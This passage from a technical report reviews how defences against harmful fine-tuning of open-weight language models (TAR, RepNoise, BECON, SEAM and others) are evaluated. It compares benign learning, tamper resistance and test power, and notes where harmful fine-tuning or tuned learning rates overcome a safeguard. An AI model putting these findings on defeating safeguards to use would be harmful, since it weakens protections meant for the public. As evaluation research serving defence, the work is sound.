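The test on sensitive prompts is the most relevant, because permitted data that resembles harmful data seems most likely to trigger collapse. Wang and colleagues built SEAM from seven of the 14 harm categories in their dataset, and training on the other seven still caused collapse, so the effect extends beyond the examples used to build SEAM.

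But the sensitive-prompt test used LoRA, and LoRA training on harmful data had only a mild effect on SEAM, lowering the average to about 48%. A stable score under LoRA therefore doesn't show that full fine-tuning on the same prompts would be safe. The Alpaca test is also easy, because SEAM's harmless gradient came from Alpaca. Wang and colleagues give no learning rate for the runs in the table and no starting scores for the exam results, so it is unclear how much either model learned.

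Other base models could behave differently. SEAM lowered Llama-3-8B's general average from 61.5% to 55.2% before any fine-tuning, and the paper has no benign fine-tuning results for that model.

Before training begins, a tester can measure the cosine similarity between the task's gradient and the gradient on general text, using a few batches of each. If it is clearly negative on the defended model but near zero or positive on the baseline, the first training steps will probably damage the defended model's general ability. A good value at the start does not rule out later damage, because the gradients change during training.

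### Scoring the whole run

Most tests of tamper resistance measure a model before and after harmful fine-tuning. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, argue that this misses important differences. A model that stays safe for 400 steps is much more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state. Their framework evaluates the model every 100 steps and computes

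TRS(t) = Safety(t) × Capability(t)

TRI = ∫ TRS(t) dt

Safety is the share of questions on hazardous biology that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general benchmarks. The tamper resistance integral is the product of these two scores, integrated over the 500 training steps. Because the scores are multiplied at each step before integrating, a model cannot do well by being safe at one time and capable at another. The published values lie between 0.145 and 0.358, so the researchers presumably divided by the length of the run.

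Small differences in the integral mean little. Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training, a defence that disturbs the model's internal activations during training, scored 0.321, and undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316. Changing the batch size from 8 to 4 moved the undefended model's score by 0.022, about four times that difference. Each evaluation used only 100 questions per benchmark. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the defence, because the two models have different base versions.

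The integral can also obscure how a model failed. A TAR version of Llama 3 had the lowest score, 0.145, because its average capability over the run was only 0.144. Random guessing would probably have scored higher, so the model may have been failing to give answers in a recognisable format, as it often did in Hossain and colleagues' tests. Checking this would require reading its written answers.

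The same approach works for benign learning. With B(t) and D(t) again standing for the scores of the baseline and the defended model, the area between the two curves, divided by the length of the run, is

Average gap = (1/T) ∫ [B(t) − D(t)] dt

For the slow learner in the invented example, the gaps at the five checks are 0, 22, 22, 17 and 10 points. Averaging each neighbouring pair gives 11, 22, 19.5 and 13.5, and the mean of those four numbers is 16.5 points. The same calculation for all three models gives:

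| Defended model | Final gap | Average gap | Drop from best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow learner | 10 | 16.5 | 0 |
| Plateau | 10 | 22.0 | 0 |
| Late decline | 10 | 3.5 | 6 |

The average gap distinguishes models that have the same final gap, and it reflects what a user would lose by stopping at a random point in the run. But it ranks the declining model best, so the report should also give the drop from the best score. If the checks are unevenly spaced, the average should weight each interval by its length. The average gap also includes any gap that existed before training, which the report should give separately.

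A tester can detect general collapse by multiplying the task score by the share of general ability that remains, as in TamperTest. If a model scores 80 on the task but its general benchmark score falls from 60 to 30, its combined score is 80 × 0.5 = 40.

### Remedies and what they cost

A short warm-up is the usual remedy for early spikes, and it adds little compute. Wang and colleagues and Zloczower and colleagues all warmed up for about a tenth of the run. If the learning rate it ends at is too high for the defended model, warm-up only postpones divergence.

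Gradient clipping multiplies any gradient whose norm exceeds a cap c by c/‖g‖, which reduces its norm to c. With a cap of 1, a gradient of norm 50 shrinks to a fiftieth of its size. Clipping helps most against isolated spikes. Adam already adjusts for gradients that are always large, so clipping all of them changes little. The tester should record the share of steps on which clipping took effect. If that share is 2% for the baseline and 90% for the defended model, the two are effectively training under different conditions.

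Lowering the learning rate can stop divergence but may not prevent collapse. When Wang and colleagues trained SEAM on harmful data at a learning rate of only 10⁻⁶, its general average was 45.5% after 2,500 steps, 39.2% after 12,500 and 25.7% after 50,000. If a permitted dataset triggered collapse, a lower rate would probably just delay it, perhaps until after a short test had ended.

Higher numerical precision helps when rounding is the problem. For an 8-billion-parameter model under full fine-tuning, the weights, gradients and Adam's two running averages take about 64 gigabytes in a 16-bit format and 128 gigabytes in a 32-bit one. A developer with one graphics card may not have enough memory for the change.

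If the defended model needs any of these remedies and the baseline doesn't, the defence has made fine-tuning harder, even if the final scores match. A useful report might read: "With the original recipe, three of five runs diverged. With a longer warm-up and a third of the learning rate, none did, but reaching the target took 2.5 times as many steps." As with learning rates, the baseline should also be run with the changed recipe.

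## Final task accuracy in published tests of defended models

The RepNoise, TAR and BECON papers each report scores for their defended models after fine-tuning on harmless tasks. All three use a single learning rate and give no step counts or loss curves for these runs. Readers can therefore compare how accurate the models became, but not how quickly or smoothly they learned.

### How large a gap a test can detect

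A model's accuracy depends partly on which questions the test happens to contain. When two models with accuracy near p each answer n questions, chance alone produces gaps between their scores with a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/n). A tester has an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, at the usual 5% significance level, if the gap is about 2.8 times that size:

Smallest detectable gap ≈ 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

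With 1,000 GSM8K questions and accuracy near 17%, the smallest detectable gap is 4.7 percentage points. Detecting a 2-point gap would take about 5,500 questions, more than four times the size of the GSM8K test set.

The formula treats the two models' errors as unrelated. In practice, models tend to fail on the same hard questions, so a test can often detect somewhat smaller gaps than the formula gives, but working out how much smaller requires each model's answer to each question. The formula also leaves out differences between training runs. Extra seeds average out this noise, but they don't reduce the noise from the choice of questions.

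### Matching scores in text generation

Rosati and colleagues tested RepNoise by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat with and without the defence on five GEM tasks, for one epoch at a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵. The table gives ROUGE-1 (word-overlap) scores.

| Task | Undefended, before and after | RepNoise, before and after | Final gap | Gain retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViGGO | 0.19 → 0.83 | 0.20 → 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
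| E2E NLG | 0.20 → 0.74 | 0.25 → 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| DART | 0.23 → 0.53 | 0.25 → 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| CACAPO | 0.18 → 0.66 | 0.18 → 0.67 | −0.01 | 1.02 |
| Conversational weather | 0.06 → 0.25 | 0.08 → 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.89 |

On E2E NLG, the final gap is zero but the gain retained is 0.91, because the defended model gained 0.49 and the undefended one 0.54. The defended model had less to gain because it started 0.05 ahead. The final gap is the better guide here, since a developer who fine-tuned the defended model would have lost nothing. Gain retained looks worst on the weather task, where a head start of 0.02 is large compared with a total gain of 0.19.

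Rosati and colleagues also trained on 10,000 harmful examples at the learning rate used in the benign test. The undefended model's harmfulness score reached 0.73, while the RepNoise model's stayed at 0.12. This makes the benign result more convincing, because the defence was clearly working against harmful data at that rate.

The RepNoise paper also repeated a harmful fine-tuning test after the benign training, which helps rule out that the models learned well only because they had lost their defence. RepNoise models scored between 0.00 and 0.08 for harmfulness after training on four of the five benign tasks, but 0.27 after training on the fifth, CACAPO. Undefended models scored between 0.55 and 0.75 on all five. Without any benign training, RepNoise scored 0.08 on the same test, so some harmless datasets may weaken the defence.

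Each score apparently comes from one run, and the paper has no error bars. The gaps give a rough idea of the noise. If chance variation in a gap had a standard deviation of 0.02, all five gaps would be this small only about one time in twenty, so the noise is probably lower, and a real gap of about 0.03 would probably have been visible. But this estimate applies only to one defended model and one set of runs, and RepNoise's resistance to harmful training is known to vary a lot with the seed.

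The test is a poor measure of learning speed. If the undefended model finished learning halfway through the epoch, a defended model that learned half as fast could catch up by the end, and their scores would still match. Word overlap is also a coarse measure. If the reference is "The Mill is a family friendly coffee shop" and the model adds the word "not" before "a", its answer still scores 0.94.

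### Gains without a baseline

Tamirisa and colleagues used TAR to defend one version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct against learning hazardous biology and another against learning hazardous chemistry. They then fine-tuned both on economics texts for two epochs, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ and a batch size of 32. They measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions from two high-school economics subjects in MMLU. Accuracy rose from 59.7% to 64.7% for the model defended against biology and from 58.6% to 62.8% for the one defended against chemistry.

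The safeguards held, as accuracy on the hazardous-knowledge questions stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. It went from 28.1% to 30.1% for the biosecurity model and from 28.4% to 27.5% for the chemistry model.

The two economics subjects have 628 test questions in total, so the smallest detectable gap is about 7.7 points by the formula above. The gains of 5.0 and 4.2 points are smaller than that, but they are probably real because each model answered the same questions before and after training, and both improved.

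More importantly, the paper has no undefended model trained on the same economics texts, so readers can't compute a final gap or a gain retained from these numbers. An undefended model might have gained ten points or none. In the gradient-sealing test described earlier, which also used economics, the undefended model got slightly worse.

TAR also lowers general accuracy before any fine-tuning. On MMLU subjects outside the forbidden domain, the biosecurity model scored 54.7%, compared with 67.3% for the undefended model. The initial safeguard accounts for 7.6 points of that drop, and the tamper-resistance training accounts for the other 5.0. The chemistry model lost 11.7 points in total.

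Some of the improvement in economics could therefore be recovery of lost ability. The biosecurity model scored 5 points higher on economics than on its general average. If the undefended model had the same advantage, it would score about 72% on economics with no extra training, and the biosecurity model would still be about 7 points behind it after two epochs. The same rough calculation for the chemistry model gives a similar shortfall. The undefended model's real economics score could be quite different, but a defended model could gain five points and still have a large remaining loss.

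TAR's developers trained another version of the model to keep refusing harmful requests, then fine-tuned it for 100 steps on ordinary instruction data to improve its general abilities. This suggests that a TAR model can learn from such data, but they published no scores from before those steps.

### One score, two baselines

Nguyen and colleagues tested BECON on Llama-2-7B. They trained with LoRA on 1,000 examples per task for 20 epochs (roughly 1,250 steps) at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and compared the result with a model without immunization.

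| Model | SST2 (%) | AG News (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-immunized | 93.90 | 84.10 | 18.17 |
| BECON | 93.50 | 88.47 | 15.97 |
| Final gap (points) | 0.4 | −4.4 | 2.2 |
| Smallest detectable gap (points) | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.7 |

The detectable gaps assume 872 test sentences for SST2, the usual number, and 1,000 questions for each of the other tasks. At these sizes, the differences between BECON and the baseline on SST2 and GSM8K are too small to detect. The smallest detectable gap on GSM8K is about a quarter of the baseline's score, so a defence could considerably impair maths learning without the test reliably showing it.

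The scores for learning harmless tasks are probably averages over three runs, although the paper's appendix lists a single random seed for these tests. One run on either 1,000 questions or the full set of 1,319 can't produce a score of 15.97%. That score does match 479 correct answers out of 3,000, and the same percentage appears in another table as an average over three seeds.

The other table contains the conflicting result mentioned earlier, in which BECON does worse than one baseline and better than another. It covers several defences after training on GSM8K data with no harmful examples mixed in. A negative gap means the defended model scored higher.

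| Model | GSM8K (%) | Gap to non-immunized model | Gap to safety-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-immunized | 18.17 | – | −5.9 |
| Booster | 16.53 | 1.6 | −4.3 |
| BECON | 15.97 | 2.2 | −3.7 |
| Vaccine | 12.27 | 5.9 | 0.0 |
| Safety-trained | 12.23 | 5.9 | – |
| Lisa | 9.97 | 8.2 | 2.3 |

Like BECON, Booster and Vaccine are applied before release. Booster trains the model so that a small harmful update lowers the harmful loss only a little, and Vaccine trains it to tolerate disturbances to its internal representations. Lisa instead mixes safety examples into the user's fine-tuning. This requires control over that fine-tuning, so Lisa can't protect a model that people download.

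Every defended model scores lower than the non-immunized model, and two score clearly higher than the safety-trained one. Nguyen and colleagues describe the non-immunized model only as the base model, which probably means plain Llama-2-7B. The safety-trained model is a more unusual comparison because its safety training used only harmful requests paired with safe responses (4,972 pairs, apparently for 20 epochs), whereas developers of released chat models normally mix in many helpful answers. Training on so many refusals and nothing else seems to have lowered the model's GSM8K score by a third, which makes it an easy baseline to beat.

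It is less clear why BECON and Booster lose less accuracy from the same refusal training. In a version of the test with some harmful data, adding either of BECON's two components on its own to safety training raised GSM8K accuracy by about four points. The extra loss terms may limit how much the refusal training changes the weights.

The gaps seem reproducible on these questions. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the GSM8K runs with harmful examples making up 0% to 25% of the data. BECON's accuracy stayed between 15.1% and 16.1%, and Booster's between 15.7% and 16.5%. Changing the data moved these three-run averages by only a point or so, so noise from training is probably smaller still. A different set of maths problems could still change the gaps by a few points.

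BECON's 4.4-point lead on AG News is harder to explain. In the paper's tests where a fifth of the data is harmful, BECON and the safety-trained model differ by at most 1.4 points on this task across four models. One possible reason for the larger lead is the scoring, which counts only answers that match one of the four category names. A model with some training in giving short, direct answers may do better under this scoring, and the non-immunized model apparently had none.

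The missing starting scores are a more serious gap in the evidence, because nobody can compute gain retained without them. On GSM8K, the result depends heavily on the starting score. BECON kept 83% of the baseline's gain if both models started at 5%, but only 47% if both started at 14%.

The defence also had drawbacks that these fine-tuning tasks don't measure. Before any fine-tuning, BECON's accuracy was 4.6 points lower than the non-immunized model's on ARC and 3.7 points lower on HellaSwag, but 3.6 points higher on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

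### Newer models and contaminated data

Llama-2-7B dates from 2023, and much stronger open models are now available for fine-tuning. Nguyen and colleagues also tested BECON on newer models, including Qwen3-4B, but a fifth of the fine-tuning examples in those tests were harmful.

The Llama-2-7B results suggest that this contamination slightly flatters BECON. Replacing a fifth of the clean GSM8K data with harmful examples lowered the safety-trained model's accuracy from 12.23% to 10.90% and BECON's from 15.97% to 15.43%. BECON's lead therefore grew from 3.7 to 4.5 points. With that in mind, the contaminated runs are still some evidence about newer models:

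| Model (a fifth of the data harmful) | Safety-trained, GSM8K (%) | BECON, GSM8K (%) | BECON's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10.90 | 15.43 | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.73 | 58.07 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 64.66 | 67.93 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.53 | 69.57 | 4.0 |

BECON leads on all four models, so its advantage over this kind of safety training is probably real. On the classification tasks, the BECON version of Qwen3-4B is 0.3 points ahead of the other version on SST2 and 1.1 points behind on AG News.

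But the Qwen3-4B scores may not show how much the model learned from fine-tuning. *Rethinking Local Learning* reports 85.1% on GSM8K for this model without fine-tuning. Different prompts and scoring may explain part of the difference from 65.5% and 69.6%, but both versions may have ended up worse at maths than the original model. BECON's four-point lead could then reflect a smaller loss of maths ability rather than more learning. Scores from before the safety training, after it and after fine-tuning would show whether this happened.

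None of these published tests compares a newer model with a non-immunized version. On Llama-2-7B, BECON led on GSM8K but fell behind once it was compared with the non-immunized version, and the same could happen on Qwen3-4B.

### Harmless training data, but no test of learning

Some experiments fine-tune a defended model on harmless data and measure only whether the safeguard survives. For example, in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and then measured the models' knowledge of hazardous biology. They used the same settings as in their harmful tests, including a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵.

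Fine-tuning on WikiText didn't restore any of what filtering removed, which is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning won't do so accidentally. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. The team didn't report how well the filtered models learned from WikiText.

Before fine-tuning, the filtered models showed no apparent loss of general ability on several benchmarks, including the 53 MMLU subjects furthest from the filtered material. However, they might learn permitted biology tasks more slowly, because the filter probably removed a good deal of harmless biology along with the hazardous material. It removed 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of training, and the team chose to remove too much text rather than too little.

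Anyone can now test this, because the team released the filtered models along with an unfiltered one that has the same architecture and was trained on the same number of tokens. The team used MMLU's high-school and college biology questions to check for damage to ordinary biology knowledge, but those 454 questions would be too few on their own. At an accuracy of around 50%, the smallest detectable gap is about 9 points.

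Tamirisa and colleagues tested 74 kinds of tampering on TAR models across biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, three times each, for a total of 222 runs. They report two benign fine-tuning runs. Six of the 74 kinds of tampering may also have been close to a benign test in a neighbouring domain, because they used only permitted text, drawn from a biology-related collection after the team had set aside the documents on cell biology. The published scores for those runs cover only hazardous knowledge.

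Tamirisa and colleagues note in the paper's appendix that in runs where the safeguard held, general accuracy was also low afterwards. They consider this acceptable because the loss in accuracy falls on the attacker, but they don't say whether it also happened with permitted text. If it did, TAR models would be hard to adapt to harmless work related to biology.

They warn honest users to keep forbidden material out of their data, because otherwise the fine-tuned model may perform badly. That can be difficult: after releasing the first version of TAR, the team discovered that a general instruction dataset they had used as harmless data contained a lot of text from the forbidden domain. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own infection-control records would have at least as much trouble separating harmless text from forbidden text.

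### The results side by side

The table combines the benign results with a known task and learning rate. Gaps are in percentage points, except for RepNoise, where they are in hundredths of a ROUGE-1 score.

| Defence and model | Task | Learning rate | Baseline | Final gap | Gain retained | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Five GEM tasks | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | Original chat model | −1 to 0 | 0.89 to 1.02 | About 3 |
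| TAR (biosecurity), Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Economics | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | None | Unknown | Unknown | 7.7 |
| TAR (chemistry), Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Economics | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | None | Unknown | Unknown | 7.7 |
| BECON, Llama-2-7B | SST2 | 10⁻⁵ (LoRA) | Non-immunized | 0.4 | Unknown | 3.3 |
| BECON, Llama-2-7B | AG News | 10⁻⁵ (LoRA) | Non-immunized | −4.4 | Unknown | 4.3 |
| BECON, Llama-2-7B | GSM8K | 10⁻⁵ (LoRA) | Non-immunized | 2.2 | Unknown | 4.7 |
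| BECON, Llama-2-7B | GSM8K | 10⁻⁵ (LoRA) | Safety-trained | −3.7 | Unknown | 4.3 |

The tests of SEAM and CTRAP, covered in the previous section, used the same three tasks as BECON's and share most of their weaknesses.

The RepNoise test is the only one in the table with starting scores for both models. It is also the only one in which the baseline clearly learned a lot, which suggests that the learning rate suited the baseline. BECON's learning rate may have been too low for both models.

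The TAR paper's benign fine-tuning used a learning rate one-tenth of the lowest rate in most of its tampering tests. A lower rate changes the model less, which makes it an easier test of whether training stays stable. The paper reports no benign accuracy scores at more common rates, such as 2 × 10⁻⁵. It would take only four more runs to train the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same economics texts at the original rate and all three models at 2 × 10⁻⁵.

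## Telling a robust model from one that learns badly

If a tester fine-tunes a defended model on harmful data and it stays harmless, the defence may be good, or the model may have lost the ability to learn. The safety score is the same in both cases, so the tester also has to fine-tune the model on a permitted task to see whether it can still learn.

### A defence that blocked everything

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, the 2024 paper behind the trainability formula, has an appendix with a small experiment that shows the problem. Domenic Rosati's group trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for one epoch with a simple adversarial loss:

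L = L(refusals) − 0.1 × L(harmful answers)

Both terms are losses on the same harmful questions, one with a refusal as the response and the other with a harmful answer. Minimising L makes refusals more probable and harmful answers less probable. The loss on harmful answers is subtracted and can grow without limit, so training can keep lowering L by raising that loss. Raising it from 2 to 12, for example, lowers L by 1. The lack of a limit may be why the damage spread.

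The researchers then checked three of the four immunization conditions with separate data:

| Condition | Data | Measure | Before the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance | 300 harmful question-answer pairs for training, 80 for testing | GPT-4's harmfulness rating, from 1 to 5 | 1.22 | 1.22 after 75 steps of harmful training |
| Stability | 100 English texts like those in Llama's pretraining data | Loss | 3.87 | About the same |
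| Trainability | 300 ViGGO examples for training, 200 for testing | ROUGE-1 | 0.1 | Model did not learn the task |

In the ViGGO task, the model turns a sentence about a video game into a structured list of facts, such as its genre and release year. Models have a lot of room to improve on this task, as the RepNoise results showed. The paper plots the ViGGO scores but does not give the numbers, and it concludes that the method does not allow trainability.

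The first two rows make the defence look excellent. After harmful training the model was exactly as harmless as the original chat model, and the defence had not damaged its grasp of ordinary text. But the sample answers show that the harmfulness rating stayed low because the model stopped giving coherent answers. Before harmful training, the defended model refused a harmful question in a normal sentence. After 25 steps it gave no answer, and after 50 and 75 steps it produced strings of unconnected words. The researchers had asked GPT-4 only how harmful each answer was, so nonsense was rated as harmless.

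The experiment was an illustration, and the researchers say 75 steps are too few to establish resistance. They also tried four learning rates, and the defended model learned harmful behaviour at the highest. The defence therefore damaged the model without reliably protecting it.

### Poor answers that look safe

The same confusion affects comparisons between ordinary models. Hossain and colleagues score harmfulness in TamperBench with StrongREJECT, a set of harmful prompts with a grader that gives each response a score between 0 and 1. The score combines whether the model refused with how specific and convincing its response was. A model can therefore get a low score by refusing or by answering badly.

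After harmful fine-tuning, Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 and the much larger Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84. The two refused about equally often, so the small model's lower score doesn't show that it is more resistant. Its harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing. Mistral-7B shows the same effect before any tampering. The base version scored 0.31 and the instruction-tuned version 0.64, and when the researchers read ten of the base model's responses, four were incoherent.

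Examining refusals separately can also provide evidence for a defence. After harmful fine-tuning, the TAR model still had a refusal score of 0.38, compared with 0.10 for the undefended model. At least part of its resistance was therefore real refusal, although its low general accuracy alone might suggest that the resistance was only poor writing.

*Gradient Immunity* applies a similar check to its own defence, which blocks responses to inputs that resemble known harmful ones. A version that blocked every input would also show no increase in harmful answers after fine-tuning, so the paper reports how many safe prompts still get through. It treats an unchanged harm score as evidence of a lasting safeguard only if that number is high. This rules out blanket refusal, but a model can answer every safe prompt and still be unable to learn a new task.

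### The joint test

A tester can tell whether a defended model is robust or just learns badly by training it and its baseline on two tasks. One is a proxy for the forbidden domain, such as the multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology in the SpecDef experiments. The other is a permitted task in the same format, such as multiple-choice questions on economics or ordinary biology. All four combinations of model and task use the same optimizer, learning-rate grid, number of seeds and step limit.

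The baseline should start from similar scores on the two tasks and need a similar number of steps to reach the target on each. Suppose it needs 500 steps to learn the forbidden proxy and 20 to learn the permitted task, and the step limit is 1,000. A defence that slows all training fivefold would raise these to 2,500 and 100 steps. The model would then learn only the permitted task within the limit, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the defence is selective.

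Developers of a new defence can avoid using harmful data by treating an ordinary subject as forbidden. Zheng and colleagues, for example, used predicting a house's sale price as the harmful task and predicting its lot size as the permitted one. But anyone evaluating a model that is already public has to use a proxy from the domain its defence targets.

The test has four possible outcomes, assuming the baseline learned both tasks:

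| Permitted task | Forbidden proxy | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | Not learned | The defence is selective at these settings |
| Learned | Learned | Fine-tunability survives, but the defence does not hold |
| Not learned | Not learned | The model resists all training |
| Not learned | Learned | The defence obstructs only honest users |

RepNoise's published results come closest to the first row. At one learning rate, the defended model stayed mostly harmless after harmful training and matched the baseline on five text-generation tasks. But those tasks have little in common with harmful question answering in format or difficulty, so the comparison is loose.

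The adversarial-loss model belongs in the third row, and so would a SpecDef model with a large multiplier, because SpecDef slows all training. An early version of *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* calls such models "unadaptable". It leaves open whether only unadaptable models can have strong resistance, meaning resistance that holds however long an attacker trains. Its example is encrypted weights, which might prevent any learning. An unadaptable model can still be useful to people who only want to run it, as long as the developer describes it as unadaptable.

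A defence can hinder the permitted task more than the harmful one, as in the last row. In one of Zheng and colleagues' experiments with an image classifier, an earlier immunization method called IMMA did this as measured by the condition number, which it raised about 1.4 times for the harmful task and 2.1 times for the permitted one.

The tester has to define "learned" before the first run, for example as reaching a fixed score within the step limit in at least four of five seeds. Many real results will fall near this threshold, and for those a measure of how much the model learned is more useful than the four categories.

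### Selectivity

Selectivity is the slowdown on the forbidden task divided by the slowdown on the permitted task:

Selectivity = [t_D(forbidden) / t_B(forbidden)] / [t_D(permitted) / t_B(permitted)]

As before, t_D and t_B are the numbers of steps the defended model and the baseline need to reach the target score. A selectivity of 1 means the defence slows both tasks equally. In the invented example below, the baseline needs 50 steps for the forbidden proxy and 60 for the permitted task, and every run stops after 2,000 steps.

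| Defence | Steps, forbidden | Steps, permitted | Forbidden slowdown | Permitted slowdown | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 90 | 20 | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| B | 1,000 | 1,200 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| C | 100 | 30 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| D | over 2,000 | 90 | over 40 | 1.5 | over 26.7 |
| E | over 2,000 | over 2,000 | over 40 | over 33 | unknown |

A test of resistance alone can't distinguish A from B, although a developer could easily fine-tune A and would struggle with B. Defence C has a fairly good selectivity of 4, but only because it makes the permitted task easier, and it would barely slow an attacker. Defence E might be very selective or not selective at all, and only longer runs could show which. Selectivity is therefore hard to interpret without the two slowdowns used to calculate it.

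A high selectivity doesn't make a model safe either. Defence A multiplies the attacker's work by 20, but 1,000 steps of fine-tuning still take only modest computing.

The step counts should come from each model's best learning rate on each task, because an attacker and an honest user would each tune the rate for their own purpose. A single shared rate can distort the result. For example, TAR's slowdown on hazardous biology ranged from about 3 to about 7 depending on the rate.

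Nobody can yet calculate the selectivity of TAR, RepNoise or BECON, because their papers give no step counts for permitted tasks. An appendix to the SpecDef paper gives some indirect evidence that earlier defences are selective. Rosati and colleagues compared the singular values of several earlier defended models with those of the ordinary model and found them nearly identical, so these defences, unlike SpecDef, don't work by raising curvature for all data. They suggest that the slowdown depends on how the weights line up with one particular loss, which would fit with the finding that some of these models can still learn unrelated tasks.

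### Comparison with the condition-number ratio

Zheng and colleagues proposed a similar measure, the relative immunization ratio, which compares condition numbers instead of training steps:

RIR = [κ(forbidden, defended) / κ(forbidden, reference)] / [κ(permitted, defended) / κ(permitted, reference)]

For linear models, the reference is training directly on the raw inputs. For deep networks it is the same network before immunization, which matches the undefended baseline used here. An RIR far above 1 counts as successful immunization. These are their results for the house-price data, averaged over five seeds:

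| Method | Change in κ, forbidden task | Change in κ, permitted task | RIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the forbidden condition number only | 90.0 | 72.4 | 1.2 |
| IMMA | 7.1 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Optimising the two condition numbers directly | 1.5 | 0.016 | 92.6 |
| Zheng and colleagues' method | 18.9 | 0.053 | 356.2 |

The first method ranks highest on resistance alone because it made the forbidden task 90 times worse conditioned. But it also made the permitted task 72 times worse conditioned, and its RIR is the lowest of the four. Direct optimisation is a more extreme version of defence C. It has an RIR of 92.6, but nearly all of that comes from making the permitted task easier, and the forbidden task became only 1.5 times worse conditioned.

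Averages can also hide failures on individual tasks. Zheng and colleagues also tested the methods on 90 pairs of handwritten-digit tasks. Direct optimisation and their own method had similar average RIRs (69.7 and 70.0), but direct optimisation failed on 32 pairs and theirs failed on none. A language-model test with several permitted tasks should therefore report selectivity for each one.

RIR and selectivity are close when training behaves as the simple theory predicts. In the earlier table of condition numbers, raising κ from 10 to 1,000 increased the steps needed from 44 to 4,603. A defence that did this to the forbidden task and left the permitted one unchanged would have an RIR of 100 and a selectivity of about 105.

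With real language models they can differ a lot. RIR leaves out the size of the gradients, which Nguyen and colleagues showed also matters. It also leaves out the optimizer, and Adam partly compensates for uneven curvature. Finding the largest and smallest curvature of a language model also takes a lot of computation. Even for image networks, Zheng and colleagues had to estimate condition numbers from 20 random groups of 100 images. Selectivity requires only training runs, and it measures what a user experiences. RIR is more useful to someone designing a defence, who wants to know why training is slow.

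### When a resistance result counts

The joint test needs two controls. First, the baseline must learn both tasks, since otherwise the training recipe could be the reason the defended model fails. Second, a defended model's failure to learn the forbidden task counts as resistance only at settings where it can learn the permitted task.

The following invented results show how much the second control can change a conclusion:

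| Learning rate | Baseline learns | Defended model learns | Evidence of selective resistance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | Neither task | Neither task | No, the rate is too low for anyone |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Both tasks | Neither task | No, the model isn't learning at all |
| 10⁻⁵ | Both tasks | Permitted task only | Yes |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | Both tasks | Both tasks | No, the defence failed |
| 10⁻⁴ | Neither task | Neither task | No, training diverges for both models |

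Only two of the five learning rates are informative, and the defence failed at one of them. With only the harmful half of this test, the defence would appear to have held at four of the five. An attacker who found that the model learned nothing at 3 × 10⁻⁶ would try another rate.

The restriction applies only when the defence appears to succeed. If the defended model learns the forbidden task at some setting, the defence has failed at that setting, regardless of how well the model learns the permitted task.

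A weak training recipe can also make a model look robust. In one TamperBench experiment, Hossain and colleagues limited harmful fine-tuning to 64 steps with only 2% harmful examples. With this recipe, a tuned version of Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. With the full recipe, every version of the defences in that experiment scored at least 0.82. Training the models on a permitted task with the weak recipe would have shown how much any model could learn from it.

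### Sound models that look damaged

A developer can also wrongly blame the defence for a failure caused by the test. Zloczower and colleagues list seeds, training code, schedule, prompt template and data as the choices that overturned published resistance results for RepNoise and TAR. The same choices affect benign runs, so a developer learns little about the defence from one poor result with a single recipe and seed.

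The scoring can also be at fault. TAR scored low on MMLU-Pro partly because 22% of its responses gave no option letter, often giving the answer's text instead. A little fine-tuning might fix that.

Sometimes a defence's published settings are the problem. Hossain and colleagues had to change them for some of the seven defences they re-created. SDD gave little protection at the learning rate in its paper, so they raised the rate fortyfold. CTRL's 50 epochs caused severe forgetting, so they cut them to five. Tuning also helped more widely than the earlier Booster example suggests. It reduced the loss of general ability in five of six cases across Booster and a version of TAR.

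T-Vaccine, which strengthens a model's safety training in selected layers, produced very different results in two tests. On the Llama 3 models, Hossain and colleagues' version scored between 0.07 and 0.09 on MMLU-Pro before any fine-tuning, which is about chance level because the questions have up to ten options. When they checked their code by repeating an experiment from the original paper on Llama-2-7B, the fine-tuned model reached 91.2% accuracy on its task. The T-Vaccine paper measures benign ability only after fine-tuning, and Hossain and colleagues suggest that the method may not aim for good performance before it. The two results don't conflict outright, because the base models differ, but either one alone would be misleading.

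Before concluding that a defence damages learning, a tester should confirm that the baseline learned with the same recipe. The tester should then give the defended model its own learning-rate search and a longer training budget, and read some of its answers. If the defended model catches up, users need more time and tuning effort to fine-tune it, which is a smaller problem than lost ability.

### What TamperBench measures

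TamperBench is the most systematic published test of tampered models. Hossain and colleagues released it in February 2026 and revised it in June. It tests 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. The models have 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters and include five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Eight of the nine kinds of tampering involve fine-tuning, and the other alters the model's inputs while it runs. For each combination of model and fine-tuning method, an automated search runs 40 trials with different learning rates, step limits, schedules and prompt templates.

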